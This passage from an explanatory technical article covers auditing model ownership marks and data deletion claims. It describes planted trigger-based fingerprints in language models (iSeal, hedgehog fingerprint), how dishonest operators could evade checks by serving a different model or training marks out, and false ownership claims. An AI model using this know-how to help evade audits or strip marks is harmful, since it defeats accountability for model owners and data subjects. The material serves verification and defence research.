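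RUV was less reliable when the company had removed only some of the requested data. With three-quarters removed, RUV still accepted the deletion 84% of the time for classes and 65% for individual images. A tester could adapt the method to marks by comparing activity on triggers with activity on similar inputs that were never triggers, but the published experiments include no planted marks.

### Countermeasures and their costs

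| Countermeasure | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous queries mixed with ordinary traffic | Treating the tester differently | More queries, and less control over settings |
| Unused triggers | Blocking triggers the operator has already seen | The owner must plant a large supply in advance |
| Repeat tests over time | Changing the model after a successful test | More triggers, and more chances of a false alarm |
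| Inspection of the weights by a third party | Hiding a mark with software around the model | The operator must give an outsider access |
| Proof that the inspected weights are in service | Showing the inspector one model and serving another | Special hardware or heavy computation |

Anonymity doesn't help much if the triggers stand out, as scrambled strings do. A tester who needs 1,000 test queries and mixes them with ordinary ones, at a rate of one in fifty, has to send 50,000 queries. That would cost about $10 at the $0.20 per 1,000 questions that Gloaguen and colleagues estimated, so the time it takes is probably the bigger obstacle.

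Repeat tests need new triggers, since the operator has seen the old ones. A mark with 1,024 triggers is enough for 17 tests of 59 triggers each, but the ten-trigger hedgehog fingerprint isn't enough for one. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, twelve monthly tests of an unmarked model have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 1.2%.

A third party with the weights can run the triggers without the operator's software and try retraining a copy. *TruVRF* (Zhou, Fu and Dai, 2024) proposes that contracts require companies to hand over a copy of the model for this kind of audit. It distinguishes companies that ignore a deletion request from those that carry out only part of it and those that delete other data instead. Its checks compare how sensitive the original and treated models are to particular data. The checks for deleted classes and individual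 samples were over 90% accurate on average.

But even a check that uses the weights can fail against a company that prepares for it. Zhou, Zhu and Liu found that *TruVRF* rejected about 80% of their deceptive image deletions but only 16% of their deceptive class deletions. RUV did better and was faster, taking 4.4 seconds on a small classifier compared with 91 for *TruVRF*. RUV requires special software that reveals the model's internal activity, but the inspector doesn't need to see the weights. That may make inspection more acceptable to operators who worry about theft.

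Inspecting a model still doesn't show that users get the same model. Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude this problem from their method. Zhang and colleagues assume a verifier can match the recorded model to the one in use, because otherwise checking the record would be pointless.

Trusted hardware, which runs code in a protected part of a processor, can make tampering with a computation harder. Cryptographic proofs can show that someone performed a computation correctly. Xue and colleagues consider the overhead of both too high for many large systems. A proof also covers only what it states, so a company that retrains on selected examples could prove that it performed every step correctly without proving that it chose the examples fairly. *zkUnlearner* (2025) tries to close this gap with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the private data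 behind it.

A less demanding option is to compare the service's replies with those of the inspected weights. *API-TAIL* runs the advertised model locally and calculates the probability it assigns to the text that the service returned. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another such test and applies it to three major public services. These tests give statistical evidence only about the requests they sample, so comparing ordinary requests may not reveal interference limited to triggers.

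### A mark designed for hostile operators

Xiong, Wu and colleagues, in *iSeal*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, designed a mark for cases where a thief has the weights and controls the service. The secret is partly outside the model:

1. A registration authority chooses a random key and uses it to create an encoder, a small network that turns text into coded strings.
2. The owner trains the model to recover the original text from the coded strings.
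3. In a dispute, a judge encodes a text, sends the result to the suspect service and measures how closely the reply matches the original.

The coded string is the trigger and the original text is the target reply. The judge can use a different text in each dispute, so the owner doesn't depend on a short list of triggers. The model also learns to add error-correcting information, which helps the judge recover a reply the operator has altered.

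*iSeal* reports an FSR of 100% on 12 language models under more than ten kinds of attack. In one of them, an attacker who knew a single trigger and its reply tried to train the mark out of the model. The FSR of two older kinds of mark, including the hedgehog fingerprint, fell sharply within the first few rounds of training, while iSeal's stayed at 100%. Random strings and incorrect keys never triggered the mark, even when the key had only one wrong character.

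The mark somewhat reduces ordinary performance. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, accuracy fell by one to three points in three of the four models listed, but from 64% to 55% in Mistral 7B. The two older marks reduced accuracy further in all four models, to between 48% and 50%.

Xiong and colleagues assume that the judge and the registration authority are honest and keep the encoder secret. The service also has to answer the judge's queries. They model the encoder as a linear network when they argue mathematically that an attacker can't work it out from a few examples. Their removal experiment disclosed only one trigger, but several disputes would disclose more.

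This design gives the tester a practically unlimited supply of unused triggers for a removal test. As a convenient control, the tester can also encode the same text with an incorrect key and compare the replies. However, an owner who wants to retire such a mark may find it hard to remove.

### When the owner's claim is in doubt

Owners can also be dishonest, by claiming a mark that nobody planted or insisting that a removed mark is still there. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested false claims using false triggers, images chosen because unrelated classifiers also tend to misclassify them. The accuser never had access to the accused classifier.

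The table shows the results when the accuser claimed to have used the method of Adi and colleagues. The strict cut-off is based on copies of the accuser's own model, and the middle one is based on both those copies and unrelated models.

| Accused model | False triggers that matched | Middle cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| Ten-class ImageNet classifier | 72.6% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
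| Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

At the middle cut-off, false claims succeeded against all six schemes in the study. Generating the false triggers took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time spent training the models used to find them.

Reference models that were never marked offer some protection. A judge can train several independently and reject the claim if the supposed triggers work on them too. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser might learn to evade this check by studying the judge's models, so the judge should limit the number of claims or make them costly. A judge could also choose the triggers, but the owner would then have to involve the judge before releasing each model, even though most would never be disputed.

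Operators could instead train their classifiers to resist misleading images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this reduced false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the middle cut-off. It also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

There can also be two working marks in the same model. Boenisch describes how someone with a copy can add a second mark, leaving an outsider unable to tell which party was first. A dated commitment can settle this. The owner prepares it before releasing the model:

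1. For each trigger, write down the target reply and a long random string, then calculate a cryptographic hash of all three together. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the text changes.
2. Publish the hashes, with the owner's name, through a service that records the date.
3. In a dispute, reveal a trigger with its reply and random string, so that anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

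The random strings prevent others from finding a trigger by hashing likely guesses. Hashing each trigger separately lets the owner reveal one without revealing the rest. Computing the hashes takes almost no computing power, but everyone has to trust the service that timestamps them. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

A commitment proves that the list of triggers hasn't changed, but it doesn't prove that the triggers ever worked. A neutral tester should therefore run them on the marked and never-marked models before a removal and record the replies. If the owner later says that the mark is still there, the tester can draw triggers at random from the committed list, so that the owner can't add new triggers or pick convenient ones. A random sample also leaves the remaining triggers unused.

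Settling a dispute still uses up the triggers it reveals, including any that the tester sends to the operator's service. Xiong and colleagues add that a thief who sees a trigger can share it with others, who may then train it out of their own copies. The tester can avoid this by running the operator's weights on separate machines, so the operator doesn't see the triggers and the owner doesn't see the weights. But both sides then have to trust the tester with their secrets, and the operator still has to show that the service runs those weights.
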